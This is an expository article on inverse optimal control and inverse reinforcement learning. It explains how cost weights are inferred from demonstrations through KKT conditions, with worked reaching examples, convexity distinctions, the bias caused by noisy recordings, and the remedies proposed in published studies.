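# Inferring Cost Weights from Demonstrations: Inverse Optimal Control, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Linear Features

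## The problem: from observed behaviour to the weights of a cost

Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning are two names, with somewhat different histories, for inferring what a piece of behaviour optimises. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost, such as fuel or time, and a computer searches for the motion that minimises it. The inverse task starts from a recorded motion and infers the cost. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes the aim as trying to "reverse engineer" the cost function from observations of optimal behaviour.

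Researchers infer cost weights for two purposes. Some study people or animals and want to know, for example, what a walker minimises. Others build robots and find it easier to demonstrate a task than to specify it. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up an object. A programmer who codes each actuator movement by hand has to redo the work whenever the object moves, but a description of success still applies in the new position.

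A learner could copy the demonstrated actions directly, so inferring a cost is not obviously worth the extra work. Adams and colleagues report experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which estimating the reward often added error where direct copying already worked well, but the learned reward clearly performed better once the experimenters changed the dynamics. A copied rule fits the body and surroundings it was recorded in, while the right cost still determines the best motion after either changes.

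### An arm reaching for a cup

When a person reaches across a table for a cup, their arm has a state x(k) at each time step k, made up of its joint angles and their speeds. The muscles apply an action u(k), the torques at the joints. The dynamics, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), determine the next state from the current state and action. The sequence of states and actions from rest to grasp is a trajectory, τ. Constraints define which trajectories are possible or acceptable. In this example, the elbow can't bend backwards, the hand must end at the cup, and it may not pass through the table on the way.

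A feature is a known function of the trajectory that returns one number, such as total squared torque, path length or duration. Write φ₁(τ), …, φₙ(τ) for the features and w₁, …, wₙ for the weights that multiply them. The planning problem is then:

minimise w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₙφₙ(τ) over all τ that obey the dynamics and the constraints.

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from the agent whose cost is unknown. The inverse problem is to find weights under which one or more demonstrations solve, or nearly solve, the planning problem.

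Suppose the person has only two ways to reach. The slow reach takes 2 units of effort and 3 units of time, and the fast one takes 6 units of effort and 1 of time. If the person chooses the fast reach, then 6w₁ + w₂ can be no larger than 2w₁ + 3w₂, so the weight on time must be at least twice the weight on effort. Many ratios of the weights satisfy this condition. The choice also can't determine the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles every cost and changes no choice. Weights are identifiable when the data determine them up to equivalences such as this rescaling, which is often not the case.

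The weights must not all be zero, because every trajectory would then be optimal and the problem would be trivial. They are also usually required to be non-negative, so each feature measures something the agent would rather have less of. Reinforcement learning papers usually maximise a reward instead, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

Some authors call the cost an energy function, though the mathematics is the same. The word comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into configurations of low energy, and it is most common when the cost scores a configuration, such as one pose of the arm or one arrangement of cups on the table, rather than a motion through time. It is also used with the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost, since physicists use the same formula for energies. The similar term "control energy" usually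 refers to only one feature, the total squared control input.

### Where the two names come from

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal, and called this the inverse problem of optimal control theory. A control law assigns an action to every state, so Kalman started with more information than a recording of one motion provides. He solved the problem completely for linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic costs. In this setting, a stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference has absolute value at least one at every frequency. The return difference can be pictured by cutting the feedback loop open, feeding in a sine wave, and subtracting what comes back round the loop from what went in.

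Control theorists continued this line of work mostly to design controllers, and they needed no demonstrator. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) traces the work from Kalman, through Moylan and Anderson's extension to nonlinear systems, to partial differential equations. As Adams and colleagues describe it, the designer picks a control-Lyapunov function, treats it as if it were the optimal remaining cost, and cares more about stability than optimality.

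The other name, inverse reinforcement learning, comes from machine learning. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed the problem of determining the reward an agent optimises, given measurements of its behaviour in varying circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. He offered no algorithm, but Ng and Russell (2000) presented three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked with Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Two of the algorithms assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, its rule for every state, much as Kalman had assumed. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell cast the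 fitting as a linear program and identified the main difficulty as the large set of reward functions that make the same policy optimal.

Movement scientists faced a problem very similar to that of the arm and the cup. *Optimal control models of the goal-oriented human locomotion* (2010) describes it as inferring, from recorded data, a cost for which the recorded trajectories are optimal. The best-known walking studies of that period are by Katja Mombaur and colleagues. According to *Generation of human walking paths* (Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti, 2015), Mombaur's group wrote the cost of a walk as a linear combination of basis functions and searched for the weights by solving the planning problem again for every candidate set, which takes a lot of computation.

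Papadopoulos and colleagues collected about a thousand walks from seven volunteers, who all started from the same place and walked through a movable porch set at 12 positions and 12 orientations. Speeds ranged from 0.61 to 1.69 metres per second, but different people followed similar paths even at quite different speeds. The researchers therefore dropped time from the model and described only the shape of the path, with curvature as the single input. Choices like this come before any weight-fitting and limit what the fitted cost can represent, since a model without time, for example, can't have a weight on haste.

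Inverse optimal control usually refers to problems with known dynamics and continuous trajectories, and inverse reinforcement learning to problems posed as a Markov decision process. This division is rough at best. For example, all three of Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also need a model of the transitions. Adams and colleagues argue that the two subjects began separately and merged around 2012, when control theorists began to use observed trajectories instead of a given control law. Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) addresses the machine-learning problem of learning from human demonstrations, but prefers the term "inverse optimal control" because it is older and more widely used. A work's assumptions (a full policy or a few recordings, a known model or an unknown one) are therefore a better guide to the problem it addresses than the name in its title.

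### The conditions that a best trajectory satisfies

To test whether a demonstration is optimal, an observer could compare it with every other possible trajectory, and there are usually infinitely many. Calculus offers a local test. At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero. With constraints the slope need not be zero, but then any direction that leads further down must run into a constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, turn this into equations and inequalities. Write the dynamics and other exact requirements as hⱼ(τ) = 0, and the limits as gₖ(τ) ≤ 0. A minimum then satisfies, under mild regularity conditions,

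Σᵢ wᵢ∇φᵢ(τ) + Σⱼ λⱼ∇hⱼ(τ) + Σₖ μₖ∇gₖ(τ) = 0, with every μₖ ≥ 0 and every μₖgₖ(τ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes in each direction. Each multiplier, λⱼ or μₖ, measures how strongly its constraint keeps the trajectory from having a lower cost. If the elbow stays short of its limit throughout the reach, the limit doesn't restrict the trajectory, and the last condition sets its multiplier to zero.

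Planning and inference use the same equation with different unknowns. A planner knows the weights w and solves for the trajectory τ, while an observer with a demonstration knows τ and solves for w and the multipliers. Because τ is known, all the gradients are known numbers, so the equation is linear in w and the multipliers even if the features and dynamics are highly nonlinear in the trajectory.

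For example, suppose a hand has to travel 10 cm in two moves, so u₁ + u₂ = 10. The two features are effort, u₁² + u₂², with weight w₁, and the squared distance left after the first move, (10 − u₁)², with weight w₂. The observed moves are 7 cm and 3 cm. The KKT equation is 14w₁ − 6w₂ + λ = 0 for the first move and 6w₁ + λ = 0 for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives 8w₁ = 6w₂, so we can tell, without solving the planning problem, that this person weights remaining distance 4/3 times as heavily as effort.

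The conditions are only local, so in a non-convex problem they also hold at local minima that are not global, and even at some points that are not minima.

### A regulator with one state

The simplest case of Kalman's question shows most of what can go right and wrong. In this case, a single number describes the arm's state: x(k), the distance from hand to cup in centimetres. The hand's next move is u(k), so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The cost is Σ(q x² + r u²), summed over all future steps, where q is the weight on distance and r is the weight on large moves. If the recordings show that the hand always closes the same fraction K of the remaining distance, so that u = −Kx, the problem is to find the weights that make this behaviour optimal.

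The forward problem is the linear-quadratic regulator, and Kalman had solved it by 1960. In the form that *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* (2020) states, with both system coefficients set to 1, the optimal gain is K = P/(r + P), where P satisfies P = q + P − P²/(r + P). The quantity Px² is the total cost still to come from position x. The equation for P simplifies to q = P²/(r + P), which is just q = PK. The equation for K rearranges to P = rK/(1 − K). Putting the two together gives

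q/r = K²/(1 − K).

| Observed gain K | Hand's distance from the cup, starting at 10 cm | Inferred ratio q/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 8.1 |
| 0.91 | 10, 0.9, 0.081, 0.007 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | −4.5 |

In the rows for 0.9 and 0.91, the hand's position after the first move differs by only one millimetre, but the inferred ratio differs by about 14 per cent. A one per cent error in the gain shifts the ratio by about 3 per cent near K = 0.5 and about 11 per cent near K = 0.9, and the factor by which the error is multiplied grows without bound as K approaches 1. An agent who hardly minds large moves nearly reaches the cup in one move whatever the exact weights are, so the behaviour contains little information about them.

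How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. For the same reach, the two ratios give predictions a millimetre apart. The predictions also stay fairly close under new dynamics. If each command moved the hand only half as far, the hand would close 73 per cent of the gap per step with a ratio of 8.1 and 75 per cent with a ratio of 9.2. The problem is worse for someone who wants to publish the ratio as a fact about the person.

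With K = 1.5 the hand overshoots by half the distance each time. It still reaches the cup, since any gain between 0 and 2 shrinks the distance at every step, but no admissible weights make this gain optimal. A hand with K = 0.5 is equally far from the cup at every step, though it stays on one side while the overshooting hand alternates. Both therefore have the same total squared distance, about 133. The overshooting hand makes moves three times as large, so its total squared move is 300 against 33. If r > 0, K = 0.5 therefore has the lower cost. If r = 0, the two tie and K = 1 beats both.

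The negative ratio still has a meaning. With q = 4.5 and r = −1, the cost describes someone who enjoys the effort, and K = 1.5 is its minimiser if the hand is also required to end up at the cup. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, point out that costs like this one, which can go negative, often need that requirement before their solution is a stable controller.

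Zanon and Bemporad also prove that if the cost can include a cross term, a weight on the product of state and action, every stabilising linear feedback is optimal for some cost that is positive everywhere except at zero. For the overshooting hand, one such cost is 9x² + 8xu + 2u². Kreindler and Jameson (1972) had already shown for continuous time that a cross term makes every linear feedback optimal for some quadratic cost. The features x² and u² therefore cannot explain K = 1.5 on their own, but they can once xu is added. However, the same three features also allow the cost (u + Kx)², which is zero exactly when u = −Kx, so it "explains" any gain K by rewarding the agent for doing what it did. When features can account for every possible behaviour, the fitted weights are uninformative about why this one occurred.

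The limit at K = 1 arises partly because time is discrete. If the hand instead moves continuously, with a velocity of −K times its distance, the return difference at frequency ω has size √(1 + K²/ω²). This is above one for every positive K, so by Kalman's theorem every such gain is optimal, and the ratio is K². The letter *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a separate criterion for single-input discrete-time systems and discusses how they differ from continuous ones. An analyst who samples a smooth movement at coarse intervals has in effect switched from the continuous problem to the discrete one.

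### Why a weighted sum

A cost need not be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. *Optimal control models of the goal-oriented human locomotion* reports work on pointing movements that instead deduced the structure of the cost from qualitative properties of the recordings. Most of the literature still uses weighted sums, partly for practical reasons. The KKT equation is linear in the weights only because the cost is. Fixing the scale of a cost with seven features leaves six free weights, which a modest set of recordings may be enough to determine.

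A cost with separate weighted terms is also easier for people to interpret than one without them. Lin, Bonnet and colleagues, for example, slide a fixed-width window along a recording of human movement, estimate the weights in each window from the KKT conditions, and treat a change in the weights as a sign that the person has moved on to a new objective.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) summarises the reasons Ng and Russell gave in 2000 for using linear rewards: they are necessary for computational feasibility, they are generally sufficient, they cover a representative subset of states, and they allow a method to relax constraints and penalise violations. The last two reasons apply to problems with infinitely many states, where optimality imposes infinitely many constraints and a reward built from a few features may not satisfy them all. Any nonlinearity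 goes into the features. For example, the cost of the one-state regulator is quadratic in distance and linear in q and r.

Linear features are "generally sufficient" in the sense that a long enough feature list can represent almost anything, but the cross term shows that this may be of little use. Whether a particular short list is sufficient is an empirical question.

Shi and Knox also defend linear rewards for new work. They mention interpretability and the fact that some later reinforcement learning techniques depend on linearity, but their main argument is geometric. They learn weights from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories instead of from demonstrations. If the reward is linear, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through weight space, and the remaining weights form a convex region. They always choose the question whose plane cuts that region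 roughly in half, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ grows with the precision required. The region never becomes empty, and Shi and Knox count this consistency as an advantage. But a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the true weights, and later questions only divide the other half.

They also take seriously the objection that a linear reward is only as good as its list of features, and much of their framework concerns how to build that list. For example, a designer of a driving task might start with "avoid traffic", ask why that is desirable, arrive at "minimise time", and end with a measurable quantity, trip duration. Studies that fit weights to demonstrations seldom describe this step.

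### Three kinds of convexity

Papers on these methods often describe a problem as convex without saying in what. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. In the inverse problem three separate things can be convex:

- The fitting problem can be convex in the weights. Then any locally best fit is a best fit overall, and the solver's starting point doesn't affect the quality of the result.
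- The planning problem can be convex in the trajectory. Then every trajectory that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global minimum, so a demonstration that passes the test is optimal for those weights.
- The set of achievable feature totals, the points φ(τ) for all permitted τ, can be convex. Then every Pareto-optimal trajectory, meaning one that no other matches on every feature and beats on at least one, is supported, meaning that it has the lowest cost for some non-negative, non-zero weights.

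Convexity in the weights is the easiest of these to get. Let V(w) be the lowest cost that any trajectory achieves under weights w. For a fixed trajectory, the cost w·φ(τ) is linear in w, and the minimum of many linear functions is concave. The gap between the demonstration's cost and V(w) is a linear function minus a concave one, so it is convex in w whatever the features and dynamics. If a tall jug stands between the hand and the cup, so that the arm must go round it on the left or the right, the gap is still convex in w, but V(w) may be hard to compute because the planner has to find the better side.

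The gap's convexity does not extend to other measures of fit. For example, in the one-state regulator with r fixed at 1, each q can be scored by the squared difference between the gain it predicts and an observed gain of 0.5. The score is zero at q = 0.5. As q grows, the predicted gain approaches 1 and the score rises towards 0.25 without reaching it. A convex function that has started to rise can't level off, so this fitting problem is not convex, although the gap is convex for the same data and features.

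Convexity in the trajectory requires stronger assumptions: convex features, non-negative weights, linear dynamics and convex constraints. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, study such a problem, with upper and lower limits on the control and a fixed positive weight on squared control effort. The fixed weight sets the scale of the others and makes the planning problem strongly convex. Yu and Wang use this strong convexity to prove that each set of weights has exactly one optimal response and that a small change in the weights changes the response by at most a proportional amount. The response may still have kinks at weights where the control reaches or leaves a limit. Because the planning problem is convex, they can replace it with its equivalent KKT conditions.

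A real arm violates these assumptions because the torque needed for a given motion depends nonlinearly on the arm's pose. Papadopoulos and colleagues have the same problem even with their simplified walker, whose position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The jug breaks convexity for a different reason, since the average of a path round its left and a path round its right goes through the jug.

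The set of feature totals is more loosely connected to the other two. If the planning problem is convex for all non-negative weights, the set of totals need not be convex, but it becomes convex once we add every point that is worse than some achievable total on at least one feature and better on none. This is enough to make every Pareto-optimal trajectory supported. The set can also be convex when the planning problem is not. In a Markov decision process, an agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start, and its expected feature totals then lie on the line segment between the totals of the two policies. The set of expected totals is therefore convex whatever the features are. A single reach around a jug, however, produces the totals for one side or the other, not their average.

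## Fitting by optimality conditions

With two moves and two features, the KKT equation gave the weights exactly. A real recording has hundreds of coordinates and rarely fits the model perfectly, so usually no weights satisfy every equation. Inverse KKT chooses the weights for which the demonstrations violate the equations least. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) set out the idea for convex problems, and *Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) adapted it to robots that have to touch and push things.

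### The procedure

The analyst supplies the demonstrations, the dynamics, the constraints and a list of candidate features. The fit then takes four steps.

1. Evaluate the gradients at the demonstration. The feature gradients become the columns of a matrix A. The gradients of the dynamics, of the other exact requirements and of any limits that the demonstration touches become the columns of a second matrix, C. Limits that it stays clear of drop out, because their multipliers are zero.
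2. Write stationarity as Aw + Cλ = 0, where λ now collects all the remaining multipliers. This gives one linear equation for each coordinate of the trajectory.
3. Eliminate the multipliers. For any given w, the λ that brings the left-hand side closest to zero is −(CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀAw, the ordinary least-squares answer. Substituting it leaves the residual PAw, with P = I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ. Multiplying by P removes the part of the slope that the constraints can account for.
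4. Square, add and solve. The squared length of the residual is wᵀAᵀPAw. Adding the matrices AᵀPA from all the demonstrations gives Λ, and the fitted weights minimise wᵀΛw subject to w ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The last step is a quadratic program, which is convex because a squared length is never negative. Λ has only one row and one column per feature, however long the recordings are.

In the two-move example, the gradients at (7, 3) are (14, 6) for effort and (−6, 0) for remaining distance. The requirement that the moves add up to 10 cm has gradient (1, 1), so multiplying by P subtracts from each gradient its average, which leaves (4, −4) and (−3, 3). The residual is zero when 4w₁ = 3w₂, so the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, in the same ratio as before. If the same person reaches again and moves 6 cm and then 4 cm, the second reach alone would require 2w₁ = 4w₂, and no weights satisfy both conditions.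 The quadratic program minimises (4w₁ − 3w₂)² + (2w₁ − 4w₂)² and returns weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. A planner with these weights would move 6.54 cm first, close to the average of the two recordings.

Fitting the weights does not require that planner. The gradients at the recorded trajectory do not depend on w, so they can be computed once and used for any choice of weights.

The time saved can be large. Englert and colleagues simulated a two-fingered hand that slides a box across a table. They used three synthetic demonstrations and let the weights vary over time, which gave 537 parameters. Inverse KKT took 49 seconds. A black-box search that solved the planning problem for each candidate took 7,117 seconds and about 4,900 rounds, and its trajectories were further from the demonstrations, with a squared error of 0.0054 compared with 0.0002 for inverse KKT.

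Time-varying weights fit into the quadratic program as long as they are linear in the parameters, for example a sum of fixed bumps with adjustable heights. If the timing of a bump is also unknown, the problem is no longer convex. Englert and colleagues tried this with a single bump whose centre and width were free, and had to restart the solver from several initial guesses.

### Solutions that explain nothing

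Without normalisation, the fit would return zero for all weights and multipliers. Requiring the weights to sum to one excludes this solution. An analyst who knows one term of the cost can instead fix its weight at 1. Keshavarz and colleagues do this when they infer how much shoppers value products, because the price paid enters the shopper's cost with a known weight.

Neither rule excludes every empty answer. Keshavarz and colleagues warn about features that combine into a constant, and constraints can also make a feature constant. Suppose we add a third feature to the two-move example, the total distance moved, u₁ + u₂, which is 10 cm for every permitted reach. Multiplying its gradient, (1, 1), by P gives zero, so putting all the weight on this feature gives a residual of zero for any demonstration. The weights sum to one, but they give every permitted reach the same cost, so a planner could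 not use them to choose between reaches. This kind of redundancy is harder to see in a list of twenty features. The rank tests used to check the recovered weights are meant to find it.

Englert and colleagues reduce the risk a little by sorting their features. Any feature that has the same value in all demonstrations, such as zero distance between gripper and door handle, becomes an equality constraint, and only the other features receive weights in the cost. For contacts, they prefer constraints to weighted penalties because a penalty on distance doesn't guarantee that the distance reaches zero.

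Under the assumptions of Keshavarz and colleagues, a zero residual proves that the demonstration is optimal for the fitted weights. They assumed that the planning problem is convex for every setting of its known parameters, such as prices or starting positions, and that the analyst knows the constraints. They also assumed that the equality constraints are linear and that a constraint qualification (the regularity condition mentioned with the KKT conditions above) holds. If many residuals stay large even at the best fit, Keshavarz and colleagues conclude that the optimising model does not suit the data.

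Englert and colleagues drop the convexity assumption, so a zero residual shows only that the demonstration is a stationary point, which may not be a minimum. Their closed formula for λ can also give negative multipliers for limits, which the KKT conditions forbid. Keshavarz and colleagues keep the multipliers as unknowns so that they can require them to be non-negative. The resulting problem is larger but still convex.

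### Continuous time

Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, carried the same idea over to movements described by differential equations. The dynamics are ẋ = f(x, u), the cost is the integral of w·φ(x, u) over time, and the start and end times are fixed. The dynamics now constrain the trajectory at every instant, so their multipliers become functions of time, p(t), which control theorists call costates. Along an optimal trajectory, p(t) measures how much the remaining cost would rise if something nudged the state. With the Hamiltonian H = w·φ(x, u) + p·f(x, u), the conditions for an optimum are

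ṗ + ∂H/∂x = 0 and ∂H/∂u = 0.

These are again linear in the unknowns, w and p(t), once the recording has supplied x and u.

For the hand that moves continuously towards the cup, ẋ = u and H = qx² + ru² + pu. The second condition is 2ru + p = 0, so if the hand follows u = −Kx, the costate is p = 2rKx. Its rate of change is −2rK²x, and the first condition then gives 2qx = 2rK²x. The ratio q/r is therefore K², as expected from Kalman's theorem.

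When no weights satisfy the conditions exactly, Johnson and colleagues minimise the integral of the squared residual over w and p(t). They noticed that this problem is itself a linear-quadratic regulator whose state consists of p and the constant w, and whose control is ṗ. The regulator's Riccati equation is the continuous counterpart of the equation for P in the one-state example. Solving it gives the smallest achievable residual as a quadratic function of w and p(0). One least-squares step then finds the best w and p(0), with one weight fixed in advance to exclude the all-zero solution.

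### An early comparison on perfect data

Johnson and colleagues compared their method with three older ones that repeatedly solve planning problems. The method from Mombaur's group searches for weights whose predicted trajectory matches the recording. The other two, by Abbeel and Ng and by Ratliff and colleagues, search for weights that give the demonstration a lower cost than alternative trajectories by some margin. The test systems were a linear regulator, a unicycle and an elastic rod held at both ends, whose stiffness coefficients serve as the weights. For each system, they averaged results over 50 trials with random boundary conditions, giving every method one noise-free optimal trajectory per trial.

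| System | Mombaur's group | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff and colleagues | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regulator | 280 s; 0.07 | 68 s; 0.17 | 117 s; 0.70 | 4 s; 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unicycle | 448 s; 0.03 | 63 s; 0.51 | 280 s; 0.52 | 2 s; 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Elastic rod | 95 s; 0.03 | 9 s; 0.89 | 15 s; 0.97 | 1 s; 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each entry gives the computing time and the error in the recovered weights. The residual method has the lowest time and error throughout, but the test favored it because the demonstrations satisfied its equations exactly. The times for Mombaur's approach also depend on a general-purpose search that uses no derivatives, and a faster search would have narrowed the gap in computing time. Abbeel and Ng's method is designed to reproduce the demonstration's feature totals and is not guaranteed to recover the weights. On the regulator, it matched the totals closely, with an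 error of 0.003.

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues added a term to the true cost that was missing from every method's feature list. They built it from sines and cosines of the states and controls and varied its size. When the missing term was large, all four methods predicted trajectories about equally well. As it shrank, the three older methods stopped improving at roughly the accuracy they had reached with a complete feature list, while the residual method's error kept falling. On the elastic rod, all four stopped improving because the solver for the planning problem stopped before it reached the recorded shape. The residual method's advantage is therefore mostly in precision, and it matters only when the feature list is nearly complete. Johnson and colleagues left noisy, sampled measurements for future work, and these turned out to be the method's main weakness.

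### Why noise biases the weights

Suppose a person holds a hand at position x, between a rest position at 0 and a light at y. The cost is θx² + (x − y)², where θ is the unknown weight on the squared distance from rest. The position that minimizes the cost is y/(1 + θ). The true θ is 1 and the light appears equally often at 2 and −2, so the hand goes to 1 or −1. A camera records the position with an independent error of variance 0.25.

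The slope of the cost at a recorded position x̂ is 2[(1 + θ)x̂ − y]. There are no constraints here, so this is the whole residual. Over many trials, the average of x̂² is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the hand and 0.25 from the camera. The average of x̂y is 2, since the camera's errors cancel, and y² is always 4. The mean squared residual is therefore

4[1.25(1 + θ)² − 4(1 + θ) + 4],

which is smallest when 1 + θ = 1.6. The estimate tends to θ = 0.6, and more data only makes it settle there more firmly. If we instead choose the θ whose predicted positions y/(1 + θ) lie closest to the recorded ones, the camera's errors average out and the estimate tends to 1.

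This happens because the residual is the product of the cost's curvature, 2(1 + θ), and the prediction error, x̂ − y/(1 + θ). A smaller θ makes the cost flatter, which shrinks every residual, including the part that is only noise. The fit therefore gives up some accuracy for a flatter cost.

The example fixes the weight on (x − y)² at 1. If we instead write the cost as w₁x² + w₂(x − y)² and require w₁ + w₂ = 1, the curvature is 2 whatever the weights are. The residual becomes 2(x̂ − w₂y), exactly twice the prediction error, and the estimate tends to w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, which is the true ratio. Both normalisations give the same ratio on perfect data, but with noisy data the choice between them determines whether the estimate is right.

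The sum-to-one rule works here only because both features have the same curvature. If the analyst measures the distance from rest in half-centimetres and the distance from the light in centimetres, the first feature becomes 4x² and the true weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The fit then tends to about 0.16 and 0.84, equivalent to θ = 0.74 in the original units, so the bias returns.

Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, proved a more general version for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints. When Gaussian noise affects the recorded controls and starting state, the weights that minimise the expected squared residual are not necessarily the true ones. Rescaling the weights also changes the expected squared residual, even though it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Among multiples of the true weights, the expected squared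 residual is smallest when all the weights are zero.

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the truth as data accumulate. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, show that inverse methods based on optimality residuals can be inconsistent, and give a consistent alternative that fits predicted solutions to the recorded ones by least squares. They point out that an inconsistent estimator may predict poorly even with a large amount of data. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions*, extends the inconsistency result to agents who are only approximately optimal. He argues that minimising the suboptimality of the measured data is the wrong criterion because noise itself adds suboptimality. He constructs a case in which the KKT estimate of the agent's suboptimality stays too high no matter how much data is collected.

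### How little noise it takes

In the example with the light, the camera's typical error is half as large as the movement. Much smaller errors can ruin a fit to a whole trajectory. Englert and colleagues added noise to optimal demonstrations of a seven-joint arm and repeated the fit with 100 random seeds, using the sum-to-one rule. When the noise in the joint positions had a standard deviation above 0.00002, the arm could no longer reach its target to within 1 cm under the fitted weights. They concluded that the method needs optimal demonstrations.

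In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022) studied the KKT equations at different noise levels, using simulations where they knew the true weights. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) report in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that, in the 2022 study, noise of 0.1 degrees on the joint angles of a planar two-joint arm was enough to cause large errors in both the weights and the predicted trajectory.

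One reason is that many movement features involve acceleration. If an analyst computes acceleration from three successive positions 0.01 seconds apart, independent position errors of 0.1 degrees produce acceleration errors of about 2,400 degrees per second squared. The peak acceleration of a smooth 60-degree movement lasting one second is only about 350 degrees per second squared. Smoothing the recording first reduces the problem, but the smoothed trajectory depends on how much smoothing the analyst chose.

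Englert and colleagues' method still worked on a real two-armed robot. They guided its arm by hand through two door openings, and with the fitted weights the robot opened the door from new starting positions and to new angles. Two demonstrations of closing drawers were enough for it to close all four drawers of a shelf. These results show that biased weights can be good enough for a robot. They are consistent with the noise results because the exact requirements already keep the gripper on the handle, and many different weights can produce a motion that opens the door.

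### Repairs for noisy recordings

The noise distorts the estimate because it enters the matrix A, which ordinary least squares treats as exact. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. In *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) therefore treat the true optimal controls as unknown too. The simpler of their two versions finds weights and a control sequence that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, with the controls as close as possible to the recordings. For the hand and the light, this amounts to matching predicted positions, so it would give θ = 1. The other version also uses a known noise distribution and prior beliefs about the weights.

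They prove that both versions are consistent when the dynamics are linear, the features are quadratic, the constraint set is polyhedral, the noise has zero mean and the solver finds the global minimum. In simulation they compared the approach with plain inverse KKT, using noise of 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the average control. For a mass on a damped spring with true weights of 10, 5 and 7, the typical error in the weights fell from 2.4 to 0.6 at 5 per cent noise and from 2.9 to 1.1 at 20 per cent. For a simple bicycle model, it fell from 3.2 to 0.3 at 5 per cent and from 3.2 to 1.0 at 20 per cent. The gain was smaller for a blood glucose model, from 0.12 to 0.09 at 5 per cent, and that model needed "very careful tuning" before the solver converged to a suitable answer. The method loses the convexity of the original quadratic program because it multiplies unknown weights by an unknown trajectory.

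Menner and Zeilinger's own remedy is similar. They choose the weights whose optimal controls make the recorded controls most probable, and in one variant they also estimate the true starting state. On a small linear system, the median run took 1.2 seconds, or 3.1 seconds with the starting state, compared with 0.15 seconds for the convex fit. The errors grew more slowly with noise than those of the convex fit, so the extra time seems well worth it on a problem of that size.

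Limits cause a separate difficulty. Suppose the arm pushes with its maximum torque. A noisy recording will almost never show exactly that torque. If it shows slightly less, step 1 of the procedure treats the limit as inactive and sets its multiplier to zero. The fit then accounts for the person not pushing harder by raising the weight on effort.

Truncation, which treats any reading beyond a limit as if it were at the limit, is an easy but partial remedy, because readings that fall short of the limit still count as free choices. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, replace each limit with a penalty for exceeding it and estimate the penalty's weight along with the feature weights. They prove that on perfect demonstrations this leaves the estimated feature weights unchanged. For noisy demonstrations, they average the penalty over the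 noise, which smooths its sharp corner at the limit. The penalty's gradient is then weighted by the probability that the true value lies beyond the limit, so a reading just short of the limit still has an influence, and the noise level determines how far that influence extends.

They tested the three approaches on simulated systems, with ten noisy demonstrations in each of ten repetitions. At a noise level of 10 per cent, the average errors in the weights were:

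| System | Plain inverse KKT | Truncation | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a damped spring | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Bicycle | 435 | 67 | 0.6 |

Truncation does slightly better on the spring, but the difference is well within the variation between repetitions. On the pendulum it hardly helps. The advantage of relaxation on the bicycle persisted when the analyst's value for the bicycle's length was off by up to 5 per cent. However, the relaxed method also averages the gradients over the ten demonstrations before squaring them, while the other two square each demonstration's residual separately. Averaging first cancels much of the noise by itself, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the treatment of limits.

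### When to use it

Bečanović and colleagues write that the method should no longer be used as currently formulated. This seems right for human movement, at least if the weights are what matters. Bečanović and colleagues propose fitting a separate trajectory to the data while requiring it to satisfy the KKT conditions, which is close to differentiating through the planner.

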